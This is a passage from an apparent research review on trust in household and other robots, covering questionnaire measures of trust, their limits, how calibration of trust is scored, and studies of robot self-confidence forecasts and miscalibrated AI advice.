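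The sincerity result is weak. Even if the label made no difference, four independent tests of trust would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The sample was also too small to rule out moderate effects on behaviour. Fallahi and colleagues acknowledge that people may do as a robot asks because they are taking part in an experiment.

A robot's manner can have a large effect on trust ratings. In a pilot study reported in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve a mystery with a mobile robot, Misty II. The responsive version encouraged them and offered help when they seemed frustrated or stuck. The neutral version answered questions, checked in briefly after long silences, and otherwise kept to the task. Among the 24 people whose speech the robot could follow well enough, average trust was 67 out of 100 with the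 responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. Overall accuracy was similar, at 66% and 60% respectively.

The responsive robot may have been more useful as well as friendlier, so friendliness alone may not explain why people trusted it more. Nine of the 14 people who had the responsive robot solved the part of the mystery that required the robot's help, compared with three of the ten who had the neutral robot. That difference could be chance, but coders also judged that the responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of its exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one.

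The trust result is also less certain than it looks from the averages. When Heron and Lau included the five sessions in which speech recognition had mostly failed, the estimated advantage of the responsive robot fell from about 15 points to about 7, and they could no longer rule out an advantage of zero. Assignment to the two versions was only partly random, and nobody had to decide whether to leave the robot to work alone.

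Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) did ask about delegation in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, with a much larger sample of 373 Italian participants. Participants used a web page to direct a humanoid robot, NAO, as it built a tower of coloured blocks in a series of videos. The robot either finished the tower or failed, and it was either cheerful or grudging. The grudging version complained that moving the pieces was boring. Participants then said how closely they would guide the robot in building another tower.

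People rated the cheerful robot 4.01 out of 6 for affective trust, which covers qualities such as friendliness and pleasantness, and the grudging one 2.95. But a cheerful manner did not make people more willing to delegate overall, whereas competence raised average willingness from 2.64 to 3.91 out of 5. Ratings of the robot's competence and decision-making predicted delegation, but affective trust did not.

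Manner still mattered in combination with initiative and success. When the cheerful robot moved extra pieces without instructions, people became more willing to delegate to it if it had succeeded and less willing if it had failed. They showed no such difference with the grudging robot. Even so, this is better evidence about delegation than the pilot study, and it suggests that people can like a robot more without being more willing to let it work alone. However, the participants had just watched the robot succeed or fail, whereas the owner of a new robot can judge it only by its manner and appearance.

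Malle, Fischer and colleagues (2020) examine appearance in *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*. They argue that people read a robot's social behaviour as they would a person's. A person who looks where you are looking is probably following what you mean, but a robot running a simple program can follow your gaze without understanding anything.

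People also infer one ability from another, because human abilities tend to come together. But a robot may ask "how are you?" without being able to understand the answer, or tutor a child without being able to notice that the child is choking. In research that Malle and colleagues describe, a robot's arms and fingers led people to expect that it could perceive, learn and act, while features such as skin and eyelashes led them to expect feelings and a sense of right and wrong.

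This suggests why an owner might trust a robot with a vase before she has any evidence about its grip, because it has hands and talks fluently about where she would like the vase to go. Fluent speech is an even poorer guide to physical skill now than it was in 2020, because robots now often use large language models for conversation.

Telling an owner the robot's limits may not correct her impression of it. Malle and colleagues point out that people don't read manuals, and that a robot's eyes and voice keep prompting the same inferences after people have learned the facts. An owner could truthfully say she knows the robot is clumsy and still hand it a vase. They present this as a question for experiments, and their chapter argues mainly from earlier research. The studies of labels and manner only partly support the idea, because both found larger differences in what people said about a robot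 than in what they did or would let it do.

### Telling sensible gaps from mistaken ones

A sensible owner and a mistaken one can give the same answers about whether they feel informed and whether they are willing to delegate. To tell them apart, a researcher also needs to know what evidence the owner has, what a failure would cost her, and what watching the robot costs her. The examples below use the earlier figures: €2 to watch, a €40 vase, a €4 mess and a €3 spill.

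| | Willing to delegate | Unwilling to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Feels informed | Warranted: she has seen the robot clear up 40 of 50 messes and leaves it alone with a €4 mess. Unwarranted: she has seen only the seller's videos of successes and leaves it alone with the vase. | Warranted: she knows that it succeeds with vases 80% of the time, so she stays to watch. Unwarranted: she has seen it clear up 40 of 50 messes but stands over it at every €4 mess because she dislikes its voice. |
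| Feels uninformed | Warranted: the robot is new to her, but the worst it can do is a €3 spill. Unwarranted: she knows that she cannot judge its grip but leaves it with the vase because it is friendly. | Warranted: the robot is new to her, and the job is to move the vase. Unwarranted: she has seen it clear up 40 of 50 messes, but robots make her anxious, so she feels that she knows too little and watches it at every €4 mess. |

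## How do questionnaires measure trust in a robot, and what do they miss?

Researchers usually measure people's trust in a machine with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The common questionnaires can distinguish a good system from a very bad one. They are much worse at showing whether a person trusts a particular robot as much as it deserves, and none of the main ones includes a question about whether she knows enough to judge it.

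### The main scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale in 2000. They took words that people link with trust, grouped them by cluster analysis (a statistical method for sorting similar things together), and arrived at 12 statements. Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the answers to the unfavourable statements, so that a 1 becomes a 7, and average all 12.

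The popular trust scale by Jian and colleagues has a weak basis. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, found that it met six of the 13 items in a guideline for developing scales, a rating of 46%. Jian and colleagues didn't define trust. They also tested single words but published whole statements, and didn't report how they turned the words into statements.

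Schaefer designed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016) for robots, cutting a pool of more than 150 candidate items to 40, with a shorter version of 14. Most items complete the question "What % of the time will this robot be…", as worded on the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) page, with words such as "dependable", "friendly" and "unresponsive". People answer in steps of ten from 0 to 100%, and the result is a percentage trust score. A score of 70% may combine how often someone expects the robot to malfunction with how often they expect it to communicate with people, so it isn't a forecast that the robot will succeed at 70% of its tasks.

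Malle and Ullman's Multidimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in a robot's performance from trust in its morals. They cut an initial 62 items to 32 and then 16, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* page, which also points to a newer version. The 16 words and phrases fall into four groups: reliable ("predictable"), capable ("skilled"), sincere ("candid") and ethical ("principled"). People rate how well each item describes the robot, and researchers can score each group separately. Fallahi and colleagues compared ratings of the same four qualities between people told that the robot Pepper was autonomous and people told that a person was controlling it.

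Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) covers the widest range of topics. Some of its 19 items concern the system ("The system works reliably") or the people who made it ("The developers are trustworthy"). Others concern the respondent's experience and outlook, such as "I already know similar systems" and "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems". Only a few, including "I trust the system", ask directly about trust. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* page rates it 62%, the same as Malle and Ullman's measure, and notes that two items were added after the analysis and so were not checked.

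Many researchers write their own question instead of using one of these questionnaires. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, found studies that ask "Do you trust this robot?", and the household-task study also relied on single statements. Scharowski and colleagues object that researchers rarely test such questions properly and often use them only once, which makes it hard to compare results between studies. The objection is fair, but a single question has one advantage for measuring delegation, because it can name the task and specify that the robot will work alone. With 12 statements about "the system", each person has to decide which task to consider.

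### One attitude or two?

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test of Jian's scale. They showed each of 1,485 people in the United States a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot stated that 50 was larger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

The scale easily distinguished the good car from the bad one, with average trust scores of 4.10 and 2.06. The gap between the chatbots was slightly larger. But the bad car appeared to be about to hit someone, so any adequate scale should have detected the difference. The test doesn't show whether this scale would detect a much smaller difference, such as the one an owner faces when choosing between a robot that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time.

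The researchers also tested Jian and colleagues' assumption that one attitude could account for all 12 answers, and found that it could not. On a common index of fit, where .95 or more counts as good, a model with one attitude scored .887 and a model with two, trust and distrust, scored .952. The two-attitude model still missed the usual standard on another index. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, so people who trusted a system more generally distrusted it less, but the relationship was much weaker than the correlations of −.95 and −.96 that Jian and colleagues had reported.

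A single trust score can't separate distrust from ignorance. Suppose a new owner knows nothing about the robot and answers "not at all" to all 12 statements because she has no grounds for confidence or suspicion. After a researcher reverses her answers to the five distrust statements, she scores 3.5 out of 7. Another owner has seen the robot do well with cups and badly with vases. She averages 4 on the trust statements and 5.2 on the distrust statements, so she also scores 3.5. Their scores are the same even though only the first owner needs information.

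Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and never combine them. They suggest that low scores on both may mean a person hasn't yet formed a judgement. High scores on both may be ideal for a system that is good at some things and bad at others, since a person can then use it for what it does well and check it on the rest.

The questionnaire's wording could also explain why trust and distrust appear to be two separate attitudes, as the researchers acknowledge. All the trust statements are favourable and all the distrust statements are unfavourable, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative wording. That alone can split answers into two groups. The researchers reply that positive emotions correlated much more strongly with trust (r = .41) than with distrust (r = −.17), which would be odd if the two were exact opposites. This supports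 their case, but the emotion questionnaire also groups positive words together, so similar wording might explain part of the pattern.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of statements when they tested the scale with written stories about AI systems. They still averaged all 12 answers into one score, and concluded that the scale is valid and reliable. A combined score works well enough for comparing a good system with a bad one, because trust and distrust move in opposite directions, but it is much less useful for finding out why an owner won't leave the room.

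### What else can distort a score

A trust score can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the robot. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that Jian's original scale is skewed towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. Scores can still be used to compare two robots if the skew is about the same for both, but a score of 5 out of 7 is not enough to show that people overtrust a robot.

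Some questionnaire items make little sense for some robots. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues asked 78 people to imagine following a robot through an office building. The robot wandered into the wrong room and spun in circles. Then a fire alarm went off, and it beckoned them away from a glowing exit sign. Each participant rated the robot on one questionnaire and could mark any item "non-applicable" to this robot or to robots in general.

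People given the sincere and ethical items from an early version of Malle and Ullman's measure marked about a third of the items as inapplicable to any robot. Nearly half of these people marked "principled" that way. Nobody marked any of Schaefer's items as inapplicable to all robots, but people marked about 15% of them as inapplicable to the particular robot in the study, which could not talk.

People's explanations for their answers are more worrying than the rejections. Some rated the robot as very honest because a machine can't lie. Others gave low ratings on the same set of qualities because a machine has no feelings. Some treated the robot's character as a reflection of its programmer's. Two people could therefore differ by several points on a seven-point scale even if they agreed about what the robot would do.

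In a second study of 126 people, half had the "non-applicable" options and half had to rate every item. Average trust scores were about the same in both halves, but with only 30 to 35 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. They also described a second robot to some participants, a humanoid that promised not to sabotage them in a computer game and then did. With this robot, the share of sincere and ethical items that people thought inapplicable to robots in general fell from 19% to 4%, although a general belief about robots should not depend on which robot is described. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people's ideas of what robots are like are fragile. They would therefore keep the moral items, since an item that seems absurd for one robot may fit another.

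They also found that the more often people rejected an item as inapplicable, the more often others answered it with "neither disagree nor agree", or with 0% on Schaefer's scale. Those zeros can lower a trust score considerably. Suppose an owner has a robot arm with no voice, and would otherwise give it 80% on every item of the 14-item version, after reversing the negative ones. If she answers 0% for communicating with people and 0% for providing appropriate information, her trust score falls from 80% to 69%, with no change in how well the arm handles a vase.

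Researchers add to the problem by changing the scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the publications on trust in AI alter the wording, often just by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Others use five answer options instead of the original seven. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers have used Jian's scale, warns that such changes can easily invalidate a tested measure. Some changes are unavoidable, because "the system" is an unnatural way to refer to a robot, but researchers seldom retest the scale after changing it.

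Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, think that the many questionnaires in use increasingly measure the same thing. They compared the best-tested ones, matched up terms that different fields use for the same idea, and pooled the statistical models from studies that measured several parts of trust. They argue that a consensus is emerging about how those parts fit together. Their analysis covers only what people consciously think and can report. It does not cover how a gradual belief turns into a yes-or-no decision, such as an owner's decision to stay in the room or leave.

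### Does any scale ask whether people know enough?

None of the four main scales does. Each has at most an item that comes close.

| Scale | Closest item | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | "I am familiar with the system" | Acquaintance, which may not include the task in question |
| Schaefer | How often the robot will "provide appropriate information" | What the robot tells people |
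| Malle and Ullman | "candid" | Whether the robot seems open |
| Körber | "I was able to understand why things happened" | Understanding of what the robot has already done |

Körber's item is the closest of these, but it concerns what the robot has already done. An owner can understand exactly why her robot dropped a cup and still have no idea how it would handle a vase.

Outside these four, the best candidate is the Trust of Automated Systems Test, a nine-item scale that *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) presents for military use. One part covers understanding and the other covers performance. Understanding a system is different from having enough information for a particular decision, because how much is enough depends on the stakes.

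Recent research doesn't appear to have filled the gap. In the thesis *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) collected 263 trust items from 63 studies published between 2023 and 2026 and sorted them into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. There was no category for information. Items about it could have been placed in one of the four, but there can't have been many, or Akyurt would have added a fifth.

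One reason may be that researchers building a scale want items that rise and fall together, and tend to drop those that don't. McGrath and colleagues found that "I can trust" the system correlated with the rest of Jian's scale at .84 to .91, while "I am familiar with the system" correlated at only .33 to .39, the lowest of the 12 items. Their three-item version kept "confident", "reliable" and "can trust". That was sensible for a scale that should measure one thing, but the weak correlation also suggests that knowing a system and trusting it are largely separate. A scale that leaves out familiarity can't detect when the two differ.

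The three remaining items may be too alike. Their internal consistency, a measure of how closely the answers agree, was .97, and Razin and Feigh warn that values above about .95 suggest redundancy, which here would mean that people are answering more or less the same question three times.

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found in their first study that people who said they lacked information about the robot tended to choose the middle of the scale, which a researcher would read as moderate trust. They propose adding a "not enough information" box beside every item. The box would be a cruder measure than the household study's five-point statement, but it would show which judgements people felt unable to make. For example, an owner might tick it for "capable" but not for "sincere".

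### How to score calibration

Even with a flawless trust scale, a researcher could measure calibration only by comparing people's answers with how well the robot performs, and the robot would have to perform better at some tasks than at others.

Suppose a robot succeeds at three tasks 20%, 60% and 100% of the time, and three users say how often they expect it to succeed at each. A user's average error, the mean of her expectations minus the mean of the robot's success rates, measures overall calibration. The slope of the line that best fits her expectations against the success rates measures resolution. A slope of 1 means that her expectations rise as fast as the robot's success rate, and a slope of 0 that they don't rise with it at all.

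The last two columns use the earlier figures of €2 to watch the robot and €4 to clean up after a failure. At those costs, each user leaves the robot unwatched whenever she expects it to succeed more than half the time.

| Expected success | Average error | Slope | What she does | Average cost of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0 points | 0 | Leaves it alone every time | €4.80 |
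| 35%, 65%, 95% | +5 points | 0.75 | Watches only the hardest task | €3.60 |
| 5%, 25%, 45% | −35 points | 0.5 | Watches every time | €6.00 |

The first user's average error is zero, but she can't tell when to delegate. If a failure cost €20 instead of €4, she would switch from never watching to always watching. The second user is slightly too optimistic, but she makes the best choice on all three tasks, so her result of €3.60 is the best possible. The third user ranks the tasks correctly but is so pessimistic that she never leaves the room. Resolution therefore isn't enough either if all of a person's expectations fall on the same side of the point where delegation becomes worthwhile.

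A researcher who doesn't know the robot's true success rates can score each prediction against what happened. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Over many attempts, the first user would average 0.24 and the second 0.14, while someone who knew the true rates would average 0.13.

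These methods need expectations in percentages. On Jian's scale, a researcher can see whether trust rises with performance, but not whether it is too high, because nobody knows what success rate should correspond to a 5. The methods also need several ratings from each person, since a single rating can't show how that person's trust changes with performance. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers typically give the 12-item scale only once, at the end of a session or block of tasks, to avoid interrupting people. The best argument for their three-item version is that it is short enough to repeat after every task.

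*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) argues that most studies of explanations and other aids to understanding count an increase in trust as a success. But a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust, so researchers have to vary how good the system is and check that trust rises and falls with it. Miller also wants participants to have a real task, a risk they know about, and a choice about whether to rely on the machine.

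*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust. Bauhs and Cooke (1994), who were among the first to study calibration, defined it as the relation between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. In the same year, Lee and Moray defined it as the match between people's trust and the system's capability. A person who judges a robot accurately but ignores her own judgement when deciding whether to rely on it can meet the second definition and fail the first.

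### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In the household-task study 32 years later, participants' comfort lagged behind how informed they felt in much the same way.

Miller reports experiments in which people's trust ratings did not match what they did. Xie and colleagues' drone game also produced a difference in reported trust but no significant difference in delegation.

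People decide whether to delegate partly by comparing the robot with themselves. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes Lee and Moray's finding that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two owners might both rate their trust in a robot at 5 out of 7, but if one rates her trust in her own hands at 6 and the other at 3, only the second will hand the robot a vase. Their trust ratings are not wrong, but a researcher would also have to ask about self-confidence to explain why they act differently.

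Researchers observe trust in action by giving people a choice. In the "trust fall game", which Miller and others devised, participants first watch or use a machine, then decide for each new problem whether to rely on its answer or solve the problem themselves. The name comes from the exercise in which a person falls backwards and hopes her colleagues will catch her.

Other researchers have adapted the idea to check people's choices against the machine's quality. Huber and colleagues let participants get to know agents that differed in ability, then had them pick one for each task. In Miller's version of this design, participants have to choose before they see what the agent would do, so they can't check its work. Hussein and colleagues studied people who worked with swarms of robots. Each participant worked with a better and a worse system, could choose between the system and her own judgement,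 and filled in a trust questionnaire at intervals, so researchers can compare ratings with choices.

Asking a person to choose between two agents shows whether she can tell which one is better, but she might not let either of them handle a vase unsupervised. Asking her to choose between an agent and herself shows when she will hand over the job, though her choice also depends on her own skill. Neither design offers the option a householder would probably use most, which is to let the robot try and stay to watch.

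When a machine gives advice, researchers can count how often people change their answer after seeing it. When people share control with a machine, researchers can record how long they leave it in charge. They can also measure how often people check on the machine, as Muir and Moray did with their pasteurising plant. The frequency of checking may be the most useful measure of delegation, because an owner who checks on a robot every 20 seconds hasn't really delegated the task.

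Visser and colleagues describe the ideal as relying on a system only when it is correct. That standard suits advice that a person can examine first, but an owner has to decide whether to rely on the robot before it moves. A researcher who scored her choices by their outcomes would count every failure as overtrust, even when letting the robot work alone had been reasonable. Researchers can avoid this by judging her choices against the robot's success rate.

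### Why researchers should keep asking

Behaviour doesn't isolate trust any better than a questionnaire does, because people also use machines when they are busy, when their employer insists, or when an experimenter is watching. Scharowski and colleagues argue that if trust is an attitude, a study that records only reliance hasn't measured it. An owner who leaves the robot alone may trust it completely, or she may worry that it will break something but have to go to work. Asking her might reveal which is true, even though observing her would not.

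The dread also matters in its own right. Miller considers reliance the better measure of calibrated trust, but he would not want a design that got people to rely on a machine they felt they didn't trust. He recommends measuring both reliance and the feeling of trust.

Ratings also roughly predict use, as Muir and Moray found with their plant operators. McGrath and colleagues found a strong link between trust scores and people's intention to use a system, across six sets of answers about self-driving cars, virtual assistants and other AI systems. A model based on demographics, general attitudes and how well the system had behaved explained between 32% and 64% of the variation in intention. Adding trust scores raised this to between 70% and 88%.

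Those figures probably make the scale look better than it is. The participants read a short story about an AI system, rated their trust in it, and immediately afterwards rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Some of the agreement must come from people trying to be consistent, and nobody had anything to lose. A better test would collect the ratings before people have a robot at home and then record how often they leave it to work alone.

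Questionnaires are also sometimes the only practical option. A researcher can't ethically let an unreliable robot drop pans of hot oil to find out who would leave it alone in the kitchen. Porter and Fealing describe defence researchers who work with automated search and rescue and with systems that take control of an aircraft to stop it hitting the ground. Until recently, these researchers could learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. They wanted a questionnaire because behaviour alone hadn't told them enough.

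## Does telling people how well a robot will do help them delegate?

Of the four types of information in the household-task study, only the robot's estimate of its own success improved people's predictions. Participants in that study had no chance to act on the estimate. In a few other experiments where people could act on one, they changed how much they delegated, usually for the better, though their trust ratings hardly changed. An estimate helps only if it is accurate, concerns the task at hand, and arrives before the person chooses.

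Several of the systems in this research are programs that recognise photographs or assess skin lesions, not robots. Most of the robots were simulated or shown only on video.

### How a robot can forecast its own success

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a method suited to robots that plan with a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the situations a robot can be in, what it can do in each, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and the reward or penalty for what happens. Planning software uses the model to work out a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation.

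The same model can produce a forecast. Before the robot starts, the software simulates the task many times under the policy and records how each run turns out, for example as the time taken or the total reward. Somebody also has to set a target, the worst result that would still be acceptable. The software then works out two averages. G is how far the runs beat the target, counting zero for any run that misses it. S is how far the runs fall short, counting zero for any run that beats it. In its simplest form, the score is

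(G − S) / (G + S).

Israelsen and colleagues call this the outcome assessment. It is −1 if every run falls short, 1 if every run beats the target, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance. The last step turns the number into words. In the grid experiment described below, scores under −0.75 became "very bad", and the next bands up were "bad" (to −0.25), "fair" (to 0.25), "good" (to 0.75) and "very good". (The formula printed in the paper on that experiment can't give a score below zero. It is probably a misprint, because some of the robots did report "very bad" confidence.)

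Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its simulated runs at each of three jobs. As in the earlier examples, its owner saves €2 by not watching but could prevent any accident by watching. Her target is to do as well as she would if she watched. Leaving the robot unwatched puts her €2 ahead of that target if it succeeds and €38 behind if it breaks a €40 vase.

| What a failure would cause | After a success | After a failure | G | S | Score | Report |
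|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A €3 spill | €2 ahead | €1 behind | €1.60 | €0.20 | 0.78 | Very good |
| A €4 mess | €2 ahead | €2 behind | €1.60 | €0.40 | 0.60 | Good |
| A broken €40 vase | €2 ahead | €38 behind | €1.60 | €7.60 | −0.65 | Bad |

The robot is equally likely to succeed at all three jobs, but the reports differ because failure costs a different amount in each. With this target, G − S is the owner's average gain from leaving, so the score is above zero exactly when leaving is better for her than watching. A report like this would answer her question more directly than "80%" does. But it works only if the target reflects her own costs, and Israelsen and colleagues expect that finding people who can set good targets could be a major undertaking.

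Summarizing the simulated runs in one word also loses information. If every run beats the target, the score is 1 no matter how narrow the margin, so "very good" could describe a robot that barely beats it each time.

A more serious problem is that the forecast comes from the robot's own model of the task. If the model doesn't include a cat, the forecast can't account for the cat knocking over a vase. Israelsen and colleagues propose four further factors to catch such problems. Solver quality compares the robot's planning software with a planner that engineers already trust, and model quality compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes. The other two cover whether the robot's goals match the user's and how well it has done in the past. The paper gives detailed methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality.

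Engineers therefore still have to check forecasts against what happens in simulation or in real attempts, and the paper suggests using the Brier score for this. A good score shows that the forecasts are accurate, but not that the robot performs well. For example, a robot that always drops the vase and always forecasts that it will gets a perfect score.

### Do people act on the forecast?

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) gave forecasts of this kind to people who could choose how much to rely on a robot. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and places it had already been. The task failed if the robot drove into a crater. Debris knocked the robot into a neighbouring square, but only when it was driving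 itself. Participants could switch between driving by hand and letting the robot drive as often as they liked, or abort the mission.

Participants' choices affected their pay. They started each task with five bonus points and lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand. If they let the robot drive the whole way, they kept all five points when it arrived and none when it didn't.

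Each participant did about four tasks without a forecast and four with one. For some participants, the forecast came from 100 simulations of the map in front of them. For others, the software picked one of the five reports at random. The robots also differed in skill. Some followed their plan, while others chose half of their moves at random. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of forecast or robot they had.

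Conlon and colleagues measured reliance by subtracting the number of moves the person made from the number the robot made, then dividing by the total. The result is 1 if the robot made every move, −1 if the person did, and 0.5 if the robot made three of every four moves. The measure is based on moves rather than time, so pausing to think doesn't change the score.

Participants let the robot make a much larger share of the moves after a forecast of "good" or "very good" than after "bad" or "very bad". This is stronger evidence than the answers in the household-task study, because participants made choices that could lose them money. But they watched throughout and could take over at any moment, so they weren't quite delegating.

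Forecasts from the simulations also led to fewer failures than no forecast. But participants aborted more missions when they had forecasts, so some of the improvement probably came from aborting missions that would have failed. Aborting can be sensible, because a participant who drove by hand along the full length of a 30-square grid would lose about three points, the same as for aborting, and the robot might still end up in a crater.

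The improvement also looks smaller than the paper suggests. Conlon and colleagues call it moderate and report an effect size (Cramér's V) of .22, but their test statistic and number of tasks give about .15, which most researchers would call small. More accurate forecasts might produce a larger improvement, however. The paper describes simulations of only the robot's proper plan, so the forecasts were probably too favourable for robots that made half their moves at random.

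### Why did trust ratings hardly change?

The forecasts affected people's behavior more clearly than their ratings of the robot. After each group of tasks, participants rated the robot's capability and reliability using part of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. Both ratings were slightly higher with forecasts from the simulations than with no forecasts, but neither difference was significant (p = .06 and p = .25). How well the robot drove had a large effect on both ratings, about one standard deviation.

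Even the p-value of .06 is probably too low. Participants filled in about 310 questionnaires, but the test of driving skill treats their answers as more than 1,100 independent ratings, and the test of forecasts has the same problem. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a conference version of the study, lists increased trust among its results, but the figures in the first paper give that claim little support.

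Conlon and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that participants rated only the robot's driving and did not count its ability to predict when it would drive badly. Some of the forecasts also predicted poor performance, which gave participants no reason to rate the robot as more capable.

Some participants still used automatic control after a forecast of "bad" or "very bad", though much less than after a good one. Conlon and colleagues want to know whether people are biased towards automation, but this behaviour doesn't necessarily show bias, because the forecast described what would happen if the robot drove the whole way. A participant could reasonably let the robot cross open ground, where moving it herself would lose her points, and take over when debris came into view. To distinguish that strategy from overtrust, researchers would need to check where on the map people gave the robot control.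 The same problem arises with a household robot, because a poor forecast for "put the vase on the shelf" doesn't show whether the risk lies in picking it up, carrying it or letting go.

### A closer test of delegation

Israelsen and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which 255 people saw maps of a simulated delivery problem. A vehicle had to reach its destination without being caught by a pursuer, and for each map the participant either approved the whole delivery or cancelled it. Some participants saw the outcome assessment, the solver quality report or both, translated into words, and a control group saw neither.

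Participants earned more for each successful delivery. The penalty was large if they approved a delivery and the pursuer caught the vehicle, and small if they cancelled. An owner with a vase faces similar stakes.

People who saw both the outcome assessment and the solver quality report completed significantly more deliveries on average than people in the other groups. The outcome assessment shows how well the vehicle is likely to do under its current plan, and the solver quality report compares that plan with one from a trusted planner. A supervisor who can only approve or cancel has no obvious need for the second report, unless it helps her judge how far to believe the first.

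Participants who saw both reports also rated their trust slightly higher. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small increase a good sign, because the deliveries were hard and the vehicle often didn't deserve much trust. They may be right, but the increase would also be small if forecasts barely affect how people answer the questionnaire. The deliveries are better evidence that the reports helped.

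### When the forecast is out of date

Both experiments gave people the forecast before they chose, which is when an owner needs it if she is about to leave the room. But conditions can change after she leaves. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) built a system that updates its forecast during the task. Each second, it compares the robot's position with the positions in its simulations. If the robot's position is very unlikely given those simulations, the system adds any newly detected obstacles to its model, simulates the rest of the task and issues a new forecast.

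In one simulated test, the robot had to reach a goal within 60 seconds of driving. The first forecast gave it a high chance of success. After about 20 seconds, the robot reached rough ground that was missing from its model, and the forecast worsened. At about 40 seconds, it found a wall across its path, and its chance of success fell to almost nothing. An owner who left after reading the first forecast would not have known that the robot had become likely to fail.

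Checking the robot's position took about three thousandths of a second, but updating the forecast required a new round of simulations, which took 46 seconds on average, most of the time allowed for the drive. The researchers did not count this delay as driving time. Designers can make the system less sensitive to surprises so that it runs fewer simulations, but then its forecasts are out of date more often. A new forecast is also useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. The supervisor of a rescue robot may be watching a screen, but an owner who has delegated a chore is probably doing something else.

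The researchers also tested the method on a real wheeled robot, using sandbags as rough ground and a cardboard box to block the way. This part of the work tested the software, and the only human involvement the paper describes is a small demonstration with a supervisor. Israelsen and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a participant study with findings similar to their own.

According to its project page, the follow-up study *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* had 21 people work with a real robot that forecast its abilities and updated the forecasts as it explored. The study aimed to find out whether the forecasts helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks, which is closer to what a householder needs to know. The page gives no results, but more information is due to be added.

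### When the forecast is wrong

In the grid experiment, people also tended to follow the random forecasts. They had little chance of noticing that these forecasts were random, because one or two failures after a "good" forecast can easily be bad luck.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the effects of wrong forecasts in more detail, using a photo-recognition system rather than a robot. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each guess, they saw the system's answer with a confidence percentage and could change their guess. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third, and 80% for the rest.

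A ten-point error in the system's stated confidence made its advice less helpful. People accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident system and rejected more right answers from the underconfident one. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the stated confidence was correct on average, but by only 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low.

Only 26% of participants with the overconfident system and 29% of those with the underconfident one identified the problem, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of people with the accurate system. Participants had practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. Even with the answers, ten would have been too few, since a system that is right 70% of the time will get at least eight out of ten right in 38% of such tests. An owner checking a robot's claim that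 it succeeds 80% of the time would have the same difficulty.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 participants whether their system was overconfident, underconfident or accurate. They also gave participants the right answer after each practice photograph and the system's overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated system now recognised that it was miscalibrated, but they did not do significantly better than people who had not been warned. Those with the overconfident system accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. The system's advice improved their accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 without the warning.

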